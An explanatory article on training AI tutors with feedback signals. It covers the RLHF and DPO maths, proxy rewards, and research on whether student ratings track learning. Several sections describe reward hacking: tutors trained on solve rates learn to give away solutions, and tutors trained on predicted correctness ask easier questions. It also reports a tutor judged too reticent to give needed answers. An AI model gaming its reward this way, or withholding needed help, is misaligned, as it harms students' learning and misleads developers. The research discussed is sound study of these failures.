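# Training AI tutors on student feedback: the reward signals in use and how they are gamed

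## What does it mean to train a tutor on feedback?

An AI tutor is a program that teaches a student through conversation. It sets a problem, reads the student's attempt, and replies with a hint, a question, a correction or a full explanation. Most recent tutors run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers can try to improve the tutor's teaching by giving it more careful instructions or by training it to imitate transcripts of good teachers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies, each reply is given a score called the reward, and the model is adjusted to produce high-scoring replies more often.

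Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, give two reasons for training a tutor on feedback. No set of instructions can specify in advance every judgement a teacher makes, and a model trained to imitate tutoring dialogues tends to lose some of the problem-solving skill a tutor needs.

A tutor is meant to help the student later do something alone, such as solve a similar equation in an exam next month. Developers can't observe that when they need a score for training, which is seconds after a reply or, at best, soon after a conversation ends. They therefore use a proxy reward, a stand-in they can collect quickly, such as a thumbs-up, another message from the student, a correct answer or an expert's verdict. A proxy reward usually has some connection with learning, and the model's training depends on how good that connection is.

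### The assistance dilemma

Human teachers know a version of this problem. In 2007 the learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named it the assistance dilemma, after reviewing experiments with Cognitive Tutors, programs that check a student's work step by step and offer hints on request. Students get stuck if a tutor gives too little help, but if it does too much of the work for them, they finish the exercise having practised very little.

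Educators have long argued over how much help to give students. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from a research centre for the science of learning, describes one camp that favours direct instruction and drill, and another that favours discovery and learning by doing. LearnLab expects neither camp to win, and holds that the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. This rules out a reward that simply penalises every explanation, because a student who has never met the distributive law may need somebody to state it.

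General-purpose chatbots are much more likely to give students the answer than to withhold it. Macina and colleagues trace this to two causes. Developers first train language models on text that contains many questions followed directly by answers. Later training then rewards each response for being immediately helpful, so a response that withholds the answer, or asks a question that helps only several turns later, scores worse than one that solves the problem.

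### From comparisons to a changed model

This later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score highly on a signal derived from people's judgements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the basic recipe in three steps.

Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. Its habits matter, as the example below shows.

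Second, they collect comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training set the pattern for ChatGPT, needed such comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score instead of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

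P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the raters' choices, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice in each comparison. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The formula also leaves out the rater's reasons, so picking a response because it would teach well counts the same as picking it because it is friendly and complete.

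Third comes the optimisation. The policy, meaning the model under training seen as a rule for choosing what to say next, writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise this quantity:

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the starting model. To estimate it, one samples responses from the new policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

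This trade-off has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write out:

new probability of a response = (starting probability × e^(reward/β)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so training to the optimum multiplies the odds of one response against the other by e^(reward gap/β). Because β is often small, even a small reward gap can change the odds a lot.

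Other methods vary parts of this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, aiming at the same optimum without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several responses to one prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A bandit algorithm chooses from a fixed set of options, such as five hints that a teacher wrote in advance, and learns from results which works best, without planning ahead. All three methods still depend on the feedback signal. Even without a separate reward model, for example, DPO passes any bias in the comparisons on to the policy.

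In ordinary RLHF, a prompt and a response make up a complete episode. The reward covers only that response, and nothing the student says next can change it. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers also call this single-step structure a bandit problem. It suits a request to summarise an article better than it suits a lesson, where a good opening question may look unhelpful until the student has answered it. Some tutoring researchers therefore score the whole conversation, which can reward a slow start if it helps the student before the conversation ends, but still misses any benefit that appears the following week.

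### Feedback without people

Much recent tutoring research uses no human ratings during training. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based training, divides reward sources into human and automated feedback. Two kinds of automated feedback recur in tutoring research. One comes from an LLM judge, a language model that scores a tutor's responses, usually against a written rubric. The other comes from a simulated student, a language model that plays the learner.

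In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) rewarded a maths tutor on two signals: how often a simulated student could solve a problem after a conversation with the tutor, and whether LLM judges accepted the teaching. The tutor held eight complete conversations for each problem and was trained on the resulting rewards with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without human annotation. *PEARL* (2026) likewise pairs a simulated student with a reward model that grades whole dialogues for correctness, teaching process and emotional support. *StudentSim* (2026), an experiment in chess tuition, took its reward from a simulator trained to respond as students do.

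Much of the appeal of AI judges is their low cost. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one judgement from a capable model costs under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from AI judges has little noise and more bias. Bias seems worse for a training signal, because random disagreement between raters largely averages out when one fits a reward model to thousands of comparisons, whereas a consistent bias remains and an optimiser will exploit it.

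Strictly speaking, this kind of training is not RLHF. It belongs to the same subject because the training loop is the same apart from the source of the score, and because people still shape the score indirectly, by writing the rubric and deciding what the simulated student must do to count as having learned. The score is also still a proxy for learning by real students, with the added risk that what works on the simulated student may not work in the classroom.

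### When a measure becomes a target

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the goal behind it. It can happen without any intent, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly for reasons unrelated to student learning.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, the more familiar failure in machine learning. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at what the reward measures, even on new examples, but that measure diverges from the goal. Typically, performance on the true objective improves for a while and then declines as the reward keeps rising, so early progress is poor evidence that more training will help.

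Economists and social scientists know the general point as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her essay is on a related subject, the audit of British universities, which examined the institutions' provision for education more than the education of their students.

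*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally examines whether a proxy can be safe to optimise. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is extremely demanding. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random among actions, two different rewards can meet it only if one of them is constant. Making the proxy narrower, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, does not usually make it unhackable.

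*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes how designers choose a proxy because it correlates with their goal in ordinary behaviour. In one of its examples, a traffic simulation uses average speed as a proxy for short commuting times. The two correlate among normal drivers but stop correlating under heavy optimisation. Under the paper's definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations that the starting policy produces, and hacking has occurred when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy achieved.

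For a tutor, the first part of the definition is about whether ratings, for instance, go along with learning in the current tutor's conversations. Even if they clearly do, that is little evidence about the conversations a tutor trained on ratings would have. The second part is stricter than the everyday sense of gaming. If ratings rise while learning stays flat, most people would say that something has gone wrong, but it isn't hacking by this definition because students are no worse off than before.

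Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a suitable drift penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that the penalty must be stronger where the correlation is weaker. The usual measure of drift compares only the actions the two policies take, but their theory supports also comparing the situations the policies reach. For a tutor, those situations would include the state it leaves the student in.

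### Telling and guiding: an invented example

This example applies the formulas above to made-up numbers. A student is stuck on 3(x − 4) = 18. The tutor can either tell the student the solution (divide by 3, then add 4, so x = 10) or guide the student by asking what they could do to both sides to remove the 3. The starting model tells 10% of the time and guides 90% of the time.

Suppose that raters who see both responses side by side choose the one that tells the student the answer in 62 cases out of 100, because it is clear and complete and gets the student to the next exercise. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of telling. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of telling by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds rise from 0.11 to about 16.5, so the tutor goes from telling 10% of the time to about 94%.

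Suppose that students sit an unaided test a week later. Those the tutor guided average 65 points out of 100, and those it told the answer average 55. Overall, the starting model's students average 64, and the trained model's students average just under 56. During training, the average reward rose from 0.05 to 0.47, counting a guiding response as zero, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

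The outcome depends a good deal on the penalty:

| Drift penalty β | Odds of telling multiplied by | Share of responses that tell | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 10% | 64.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 15% | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% | 62.7 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 45% | 60.5 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% | 55.6 |
| 0.05 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% | 55.0 |

A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits any good changes the reward would produce. If the raters had been right that telling was the better response, training with a penalty of 1.0 would have raised the tutor's rate of telling only from 10% to 15%.

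The raters in this example were not badly wrong, since they preferred the guiding response more than a third of the time. The trained tutor now gives that response in only about 6% of cases, so training has turned a mild majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour. The reward model may also look sound on inspection. It may correctly score both responses far above a muddled hint or an algebra mistake, and its scores may correlate quite well with learning across everything the starting tutor says. Its error concerns one pair of acceptable responses, so a check of its overall accuracy could easily miss it.

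A real training run may not reach the exact optimum, so the 94% figure shows which way training pushes the tutor but doesn't predict how far it will go. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues got a similar result with a simulated student. They trained one version of their tutor with the judges' penalty set to zero, so the reward for its teaching depended only on whether the student then solved the same problem while still able to see the conversation. The tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of test dialogues before training and 89.5% after.

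## Which feedback signals are AI tutors trained on?

The tutor in that experiment learned mainly from one signal, whether the student solved the current problem. Developers could use several others, but most published studies don't train a tutor on any of them. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only 15 trained the model specifically for tutoring, while 77 assessed the quality of the teaching and 34 measured some outcome for the learner or the task.

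| Signal | Who supplies it | How soon it arrives | What it omits | Cheapest way to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student ratings | Students who choose to rate | Seconds after a reply, or at the end of a session | What the student can later do alone; the views of students who don't rate | Praise, agree, and give a clear and complete answer |
| Engagement: messages sent, sessions finished, return visits | The platform's logs | Seconds to weeks | Whether the activity involved any thinking | Prolong the conversation, or make the tasks easy and pleasant |
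| Correctness on the current problem | An answer checker | When the student submits an answer | How much of the work the tutor did | Give away the solution |
| Predicted correctness of the next reply | A model of the student, fitted to past dialogues | Before the student has replied | Everything after the next reply; how much the question demanded | Ask an easier question |
| Expert or teacher preferences | People who compare or grade replies | Days or weeks to collect; seconds once a reward model imitates them | What the student took from the reply | Adopt the visible habits of good teaching, needed or not |
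| LLM-judge rubrics | A language model with written criteria | Seconds | Whatever the criteria leave out, including the effect on the student | Include the moves and phrases that the rubric names |
| Tests after the dialogue | A real or simulated student | Minutes to months | Skills outside the test; interest and confidence | Coach the student on the test questions |

The last column is mostly inference from what each signal measures, though Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor did learn to give solutions away.

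Timing affects how well a training algorithm can identify which replies to make more likely. A test at the end of a long conversation gives one score for all the tutor's replies, so it's unclear which of them helped. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off between frequent and delayed rewards. Frequent rewards are easier to learn from but also easier to game. Delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisy, and researchers usually have to get them from simulated students.

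Even a test after the dialogue doesn't measure everything a teacher would care about. Macina and colleagues reward a tutor for a simulated student's learning gain, and they acknowledge that this gives the tutor no incentive to build rapport or offer encouragement. They suggest that future work train tutors on several objectives at once.

Preferences have the best-documented training methods of any feedback signal, but they come from very different sources. In the three projects below, they came from a language model's example, a formula, and human raters.

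### Manufactured preferences for guidance

Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, wanted models to favour hints over direct answers. Teachers' comparisons of replies are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers generated comparisons using models. An OpenAI GPT model played a student with a biology question, and GPT-4 and a small open model each replied to the same conversation as the tutor. The small model had so far been trained only to imitate GPT-4's tutoring. Each tutor labelled its reply with a verdict on the student's last answer, the teaching action it had chosen, and the student's progress through the steps of the problem. If any label differed, the researchers recorded GPT-4's reply as preferred and the small model's as rejected.

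In an example from a preprint of the same paper by Sonkar and colleagues, a simulated student thinks that the vacuole in a plant cell stores energy. In the preferred reply, the tutor says this is close and invites another guess before any hints. In the rejected reply, the tutor just explains that vacuoles store water and nutrients.

The researchers then trained small models on these pairs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. For each pair, DPO minimises

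loss = −log σ(β × log[p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)] − β × log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)])

Here p is a reply's probability under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β times each reply's log(p/p₀) in place of its reward score. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected reply to the preferred one.

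The test measured how often each model's labels matched those in 450 further conversations generated by GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, matched 64% of the labels after imitation alone and 77% after DPO. Mistral rose from 65% to 74%, and Zephyr from 23% to 73%. By the eighth round of conversation, the imitation-only Llama had fallen from 75% to 60%, while the preference-trained versions stayed at around 75%.

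A second test used perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Before imitation training, Llama's perplexity was about the same for a hint after a mistake (2.02) as for an immediate solution (2.04). The figures were 1.77 and 2.44 after imitation, and 1.70 and 2.45 after DPO. Imitation produced most of the shift for Llama, and for Mistral, KTO slightly narrowed the gap that imitation had opened. Sonkar and colleagues nevertheless present these results as compelling evidence for preference training over imitation.

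The larger reservation is that the method assumes GPT-4's reply is always better. A preference pair can arise because the tutors disagreed about whether the student was right, even if both gave the same amount of help. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with GPT-4's way of tutoring, and no students took part. GPT-4's approach does allow the tutor to give a solution after several failed attempts.

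### Pairs ranked by the student's predicted answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) added an estimate of what the student would do next. Their data came from MathDial, a set of dialogues about school maths problems in which crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played students who had made a mistake. At each point in a dialogue they gathered four possible replies: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o, and one each from two smaller Llama models. They included the weaker models because DPO benefits from bad examples.

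Each reply received two scores. The first came from LLMKT, a language model that tracks which skills a student seems to have mastered and estimates the probability that their next answer will be correct. The second came from GPT-4o acting as an LLM judge. It checked whether the reply was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the error, offered a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student, and then gave an overall mark from 1 to 10. The combined score was

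s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

where y is the predicted probability of a correct answer, r is the judge's mark rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets the balance between them. The main experiment used λ = 0.5. One reply counted as preferred over another if its score was higher by more than 0.1, and the researchers discarded closer pairs as too noisy. This gave 9,662 pairs for training Llama 3.1 8B, which had first learned to imitate GPT-4o. They used a fairly weak drift penalty (β = 0.1) because they found that the model had to move well away from its starting point before LLMKT's predictions rose.

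One test dialogue shows how the score works. Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has mistaken the $60 she takes per dozen for profit. The human tutor reminds the student that the strawberries cost money and says to try again. LLMKT predicts a 0.33 chance of a correct answer, and the judge gives the reply 4 out of 10. GPT-4o works out the profit on each half dozen and asks for the total, which scores 0.59 and 10. If r is the mark divided by ten, the combined scores are about 0.37 and 0.80, so GPT-4o's reply would be preferred by a wide margin. The trained tutor instead asks the student for the cost of half a dozen, ending with "how much is $50 divided by 2?" This scores 0.84 from LLMKT and 10 from the judge, for a combined score of 0.92.

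On the test set, the trained tutor's replies had an average predicted correctness of 0.65, against 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The judge gave the trained tutor an average mark of 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40, and gave the human tutors 6.97. Scarlatos and colleagues report that the trained tutor raised predicted correctness mainly by asking concrete questions that were easier to answer.

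Splitting a hard problem into steps may be good teaching, since many tutors do it, but it is also the easiest way to raise this signal. A student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding the difference between takings and profit, and the score doesn't account for how much a correct answer would show about the student's understanding. Scarlatos and colleagues found that some of the tutor's questions required only simple arithmetic, though most were more involved.

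The 0.65 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because LLMKT supplied part of the training signal and was also used to evaluate the tutor. Given one turn that the student answered correctly and one answered incorrectly, LLMKT assigns the correct one the higher probability about 76% of the time, and those students were simulated. Two university students who compared replies at 50 points in the dialogues favoured the trained tutor on average. However, their rankings of which reply would lead to a correct answer hardly agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with LLMKT (0.08). Scarlatos and colleagues call the absence of real students their most significant limitation.

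Raising λ from 0.75 to 1, which removes the judge, did not further improve predicted correctness. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0, which removes the student model, reduced the judge's marks.

### LearnLM: preferences about following instructions

LearnLM is Google's project to adapt its Gemini models for teaching. According to *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on a rival approach, the project's early data from contractors posing as students was too noisy for training, so the team switched to synthetic conversations. *LearnLM* (2024) reports that by the next version, the team had concluded from talks with schools and education companies that ideal tutoring was too hard to define across ages, subjects and cultures. They decided instead to train the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer wrote.

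Each training conversation therefore opened with a teaching instruction, such as to avoid revealing the answer or to use a motivating tone. The model first learned from example conversations. Raters then judged how closely its replies followed the instruction, and the team used these judgements to fit a reward model for RLHF. The earlier score r(A) becomes r(A, given the instruction and the conversation so far), so the same hint can score well under one instruction and badly under another. The team found reinforcement learning significantly more effective than imitation for getting the model to follow these instructions. They mixed the teaching data into Gemini's general training so that the model wouldn't lose its other skills.

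The quality of this reward depends on the instruction. If a teacher writes "do not give away the answer", a reply that follows the instruction scores well even when the student needs to see a worked solution. One participant in the evaluation complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them.

To evaluate LearnLM, pedagogy experts played students in 49 scenarios, and a second group of experts compared the resulting conversations. The second group preferred LearnLM by an average of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures measure strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons won. The Gemini comparison is the most informative because LearnLM is Gemini 1.5 Pro with the teaching data added. However, the experts who had played the students showed no substantial preference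 between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude. The team acknowledges that it is unclear how well high marks for teaching translate into learning.

A similar split appeared the following year, after Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), also by Google's LearnLM team, 189 educators played students and rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goals. Experts who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but judged it a poor tutor. Training on the ratings given in the student role would produce a different tutor from training on the experts' ratings, even though teachers supplied both.

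### What companies disclose about ratings and engagement

A company that collects thumbs-ups can use them as a reward, so that training changes the model to get more of them. It can also use them to decide an A/B test, which gives users one of two versions at random and keeps the version that scores better. Or it can monitor them on a dashboard, which changes nothing until somebody acts on the results. The risks differ because training can produce behaviour that nobody designed, whereas an A/B test only chooses between versions that somebody has already built. But a company that decides hundreds of tests by thumbs-ups will also gradually push its product towards getting more of them.

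Google gives the most specific account of its training. *LearnLM* describes training on human feedback from raters, who judged how well replies followed instructions. It describes no training on students' ratings or engagement. The team asked the experts who played students how interested they had become in the topic and whether they would use the tutor again, but used the answers only for evaluation.

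OpenAI built study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, on written instructions. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked "through iteration and student feedback". This leaves open whether the feedback will serve as a reward or only guide the people who design the training.

OpenAI has since tested study mode on exam scores, a much better basis for choosing a version than clicks or ratings. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students. A control group used ordinary online resources without AI, and two other groups each used a different variant of study mode. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group, and the effect was consistent for both variants.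 In neuroscience, OpenAI found no clear difference between the students with access to study mode and the control group.

The same announcement introduced a set of measurement tools. Some automatically label students' conversations for engagement and error correction, some grade the teaching and whether the student achieved their aim, and others track a student's persistence over time. OpenAI wants to use the system to improve its models based on learning outcomes, but the announcement doesn't specify which scores, if any, would become rewards. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly sceptical of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. The tools partly address that concern because they include established third-party tests and can use exam results.

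In November 2026, OpenAI published *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* and released a report for governments with it. According to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), the report warns that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. OpenAI also runs a research network, the Learning Lab, whose findings are meant to inform its products, according to Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. None of these documents reports that OpenAI has trained study mode on student ratings or engagement.

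Less is clear about the other providers. Scarlatos and colleagues list Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, among those that developers built by refining prompts, which involves no reward. Khan Academy's published benchmark for spotting mistakes in maths is a tool for evaluation. Anthropic's Claude has a learning mode that asks guiding questions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* describes how it behaves without mentioning what trained it. Duolingo has published work on a bandit algorithm that chooses the wording of practice reminders and earns a reward when the learner completes a lesson soon afterwards. That reward measures engagement, but it trains the reminder system rather than a tutor. These accounts don't show whether ratings or engagement are used to train the language models behind any of the three companies' teaching features.

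### Signals that the law restricts

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. A developer therefore can't reward a school's AI tutor for reducing boredom detected by a webcam or frustration detected in a student's voice.

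According to the Commission's interpretation, the ban doesn't cover inferring frustration from the words a student types. It also doesn't cover a language app that someone chooses to use outside school, but it does apply if a school requires its students to use the app. The ban doesn't cover ratings, message counts, answers or test scores, but EU data protection law still governs how companies collect and reuse them when they relate to an identifiable student.

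Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that future work add estimates of students' emotions and engagement to the reward. In an EU school, a developer could estimate emotions from what students write, but not from their faces or voices.

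## Do students' ratings show how much they learned?

Universities have asked students to rate their teachers since the 1920s, and nearly all colleges in North America now do. Many use the ratings to decide hiring, pay and promotion, so researchers have spent decades checking whether students learn more from highly rated teachers. There is much less evidence about AI tutors, and most of it doesn't include any test of learning.

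### Learning more while feeling that one learned less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split the students between two rooms for a class on static equilibrium. In one room, the instructor lectured and solved example problems while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups while the instructor walked round to help, and then received the same full solutions. The students swapped methods for a class on fluids, so all 149 experienced both. Both methods used the same slides and handouts.

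At the end of each class, students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by a colleague who had seen the learning objectives but not the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to move a median student to about the 68th percentile, but they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and would have preferred all their physics classes to be taught as lectures.

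Students in both rooms were taught the same content, so the teaching method most likely caused both differences. But the experiment covered only two class meetings at one university, and because students took the test immediately, it doesn't show how much they remembered later.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a similar gap in a survey of college courses. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. The study links part of that gap to how well instructors ran the activities. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016), a small experiment with 39 students, found that those in an active workshop had more knowledge and confidence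 but did not give better evaluations. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomised crossover trial, medical students instead felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The paper tentatively suggests that these students may be better at judging their own learning because they already had degrees and a year of medical school.

### Ratings and results in later courses

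A test straight after class can miss the learning that matters most. Carrell and West (2010) looked further ahead in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, using records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives every section of a course the same exams, and requires all students to take later courses that build on the early ones. In calculus, each professor marks one exam question for all the students, so a lenient professor can't raise only their own class's scores.

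Carrell and West estimated each calculus professor's effect on how well students did in calculus and how well the same students did in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). The pattern held for all six rating questions they report, including one that asked students how much they had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-highest ratings.

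Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Professors see the exam in advance, and some may teach closely to it, which would help students in calculus without giving them the understanding they need later. The differences between professors were also small. A professor one standard deviation better raised students' scores by about 5% of a standard deviation. In an earlier working paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, a milder result than the negative one for calculus. It seems safer to conclude that ratings were of little use for predicting later learning than that students generally punish good teachers.

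### The dispute over the averages

Most of the evidence in favour of ratings comes from multisection studies, where several instructors teach sections of the same course and all the students take the same final exam. Researchers then check whether the sections with higher average ratings also have higher average exam scores. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and reported an average correlation of 0.43. He concluded that "students do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they had learned. Other researchers cited this work for decades as proof that ratings are valid. Defenders also argue that students are uniquely placed to judge because they sit through the classes.

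*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) re-examined the older analyses and then analyzed a new set of 97 multisection studies. Many of these studies had fewer than ten sections. In a study that small, only a very large correlation is statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so the published small studies exaggerate the link between ratings and learning. Some small studies reported correlations above 0.9, while the largest studies found little or no correlation.

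| Studies included | Average correlation | After correcting for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| The 34 that controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.07, which is compatible with no relationship. The studies with controls deserve more weight because students usually choose their own sections, and a section full of strong students may have both good ratings and good exam results.

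In the defenders' favor, a weak correlation doesn't prove that students judge badly. If professors differ as little as they did at the Air Force Academy, chance differences between classes of 20 students would far outweigh the professors' own effects. A rough calculation suggests that even a perfectly accurate rating would then correlate with average exam scores at only about 0.2, or about 0.4 if the professors' effects were twice as large. But this explains the uncorrected averages much better than it explains a corrected figure near zero. Such a weak signal would also be hard to train a tutor on, whatever the reason for it.

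Uttl and colleagues object to using ratings for decisions about jobs and pay. They consider it uncontroversial for professors to use ratings as feedback for their own benefit.

### Ratings of AI tutors

The largest set of ratings comes from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where a tutor based on GPT-4 comments on code that fails the automatic tests. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 submissions from two semesters, each with a differently prompted tutor. Students rated the feedback on about 38% of the submissions. An LLM judge scored each feedback message on eight aspects of teaching quality. It also compared the student's code before and after the message to estimate which sentences the student had acted on and whether they had applied them correctly.

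Students who acted on every sentence of a message had about 1.5 times the odds of calling it helpful, compared with students who acted on none. Students who applied the advice correctly also tended to give better ratings. Most measures of teaching quality had no clear relationship with ratings. With all the measures in one model, the exceptions were offering relevant guidance, which multiplied the odds of a good rating by about 1.4, and identifying the student's mistake, which lowered them. Niousha and colleagues take this to mean that students want to know what to do next and get less from a message that only points out an error.

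Niousha and colleagues conclude that students' behaviour is more strongly associated with ratings than teaching quality is. The individual measures of behaviour were more consistently associated with ratings, but as a group they predicted ratings no better than the measures of teaching quality. Pseudo-R², a rough measure of how far a model improves on always guessing the average, was 0.0047 for behaviour and 0.0048 for teaching quality. Both figures are tiny, so almost everything that decides a student's rating lies outside these measures. The rating scale is also partly circular, because its highest option was "helpful, all fixed", which a student whose code now works has an obvious reason to choose. The study did not measure learning, and the researchers don't treat helpfulness as a substitute for it.

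*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) measured learning in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each student got one of two tutors at random. The Socratic tutor answered requests with questions that prompted students to reason towards a solution. The prompt-refinement tutor asked students to improve vague requests, offered two better versions, and then answered. The analysis covers 66 students who attended the last of three lab sessions.

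The choice of tutor made no significant difference to learning in the first two sessions. In the third, students with the Socratic tutor improved by 0.72 standard deviations more between the tests before and after the session, but they had started 0.52 behind, so they finished only about 0.2 ahead. Much of their larger gain was catching up, and some may have been chance, since groups that happen to score low on one test tend to score closer to average on the next.

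Students nevertheless rated the Socratic tutor lower for helping them learn (by about 0.5 standard deviations) and for helping them write useful prompts (0.6). Their later behavior doesn't fit the second rating very well. When 52 of the students later used an unrestricted chatbot for a project, 13 of the 29 from the Socratic group mostly asked for explanations and concepts, compared with 4 of the 23 from the prompt-refinement group. Project groups with more students who mostly asked for explanations and concepts also got higher marks for understanding than groups with more students who mainly asked for debugging help. Brender and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect ease of use, noting that students copied 17 of 35 suggested prompts without revising them.

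A tutor can also get lower ratings by asking students to think before it helps them. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, tested this in an online data science course at the University of Michigan, where students could request hints generated by GPT-4. In a first trial with 34 students, the system asked some of them to write an optional reflection before each hint. Those students rated 54% of their hints helpful, while students who weren't asked to reflect rated 61% helpful. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance.

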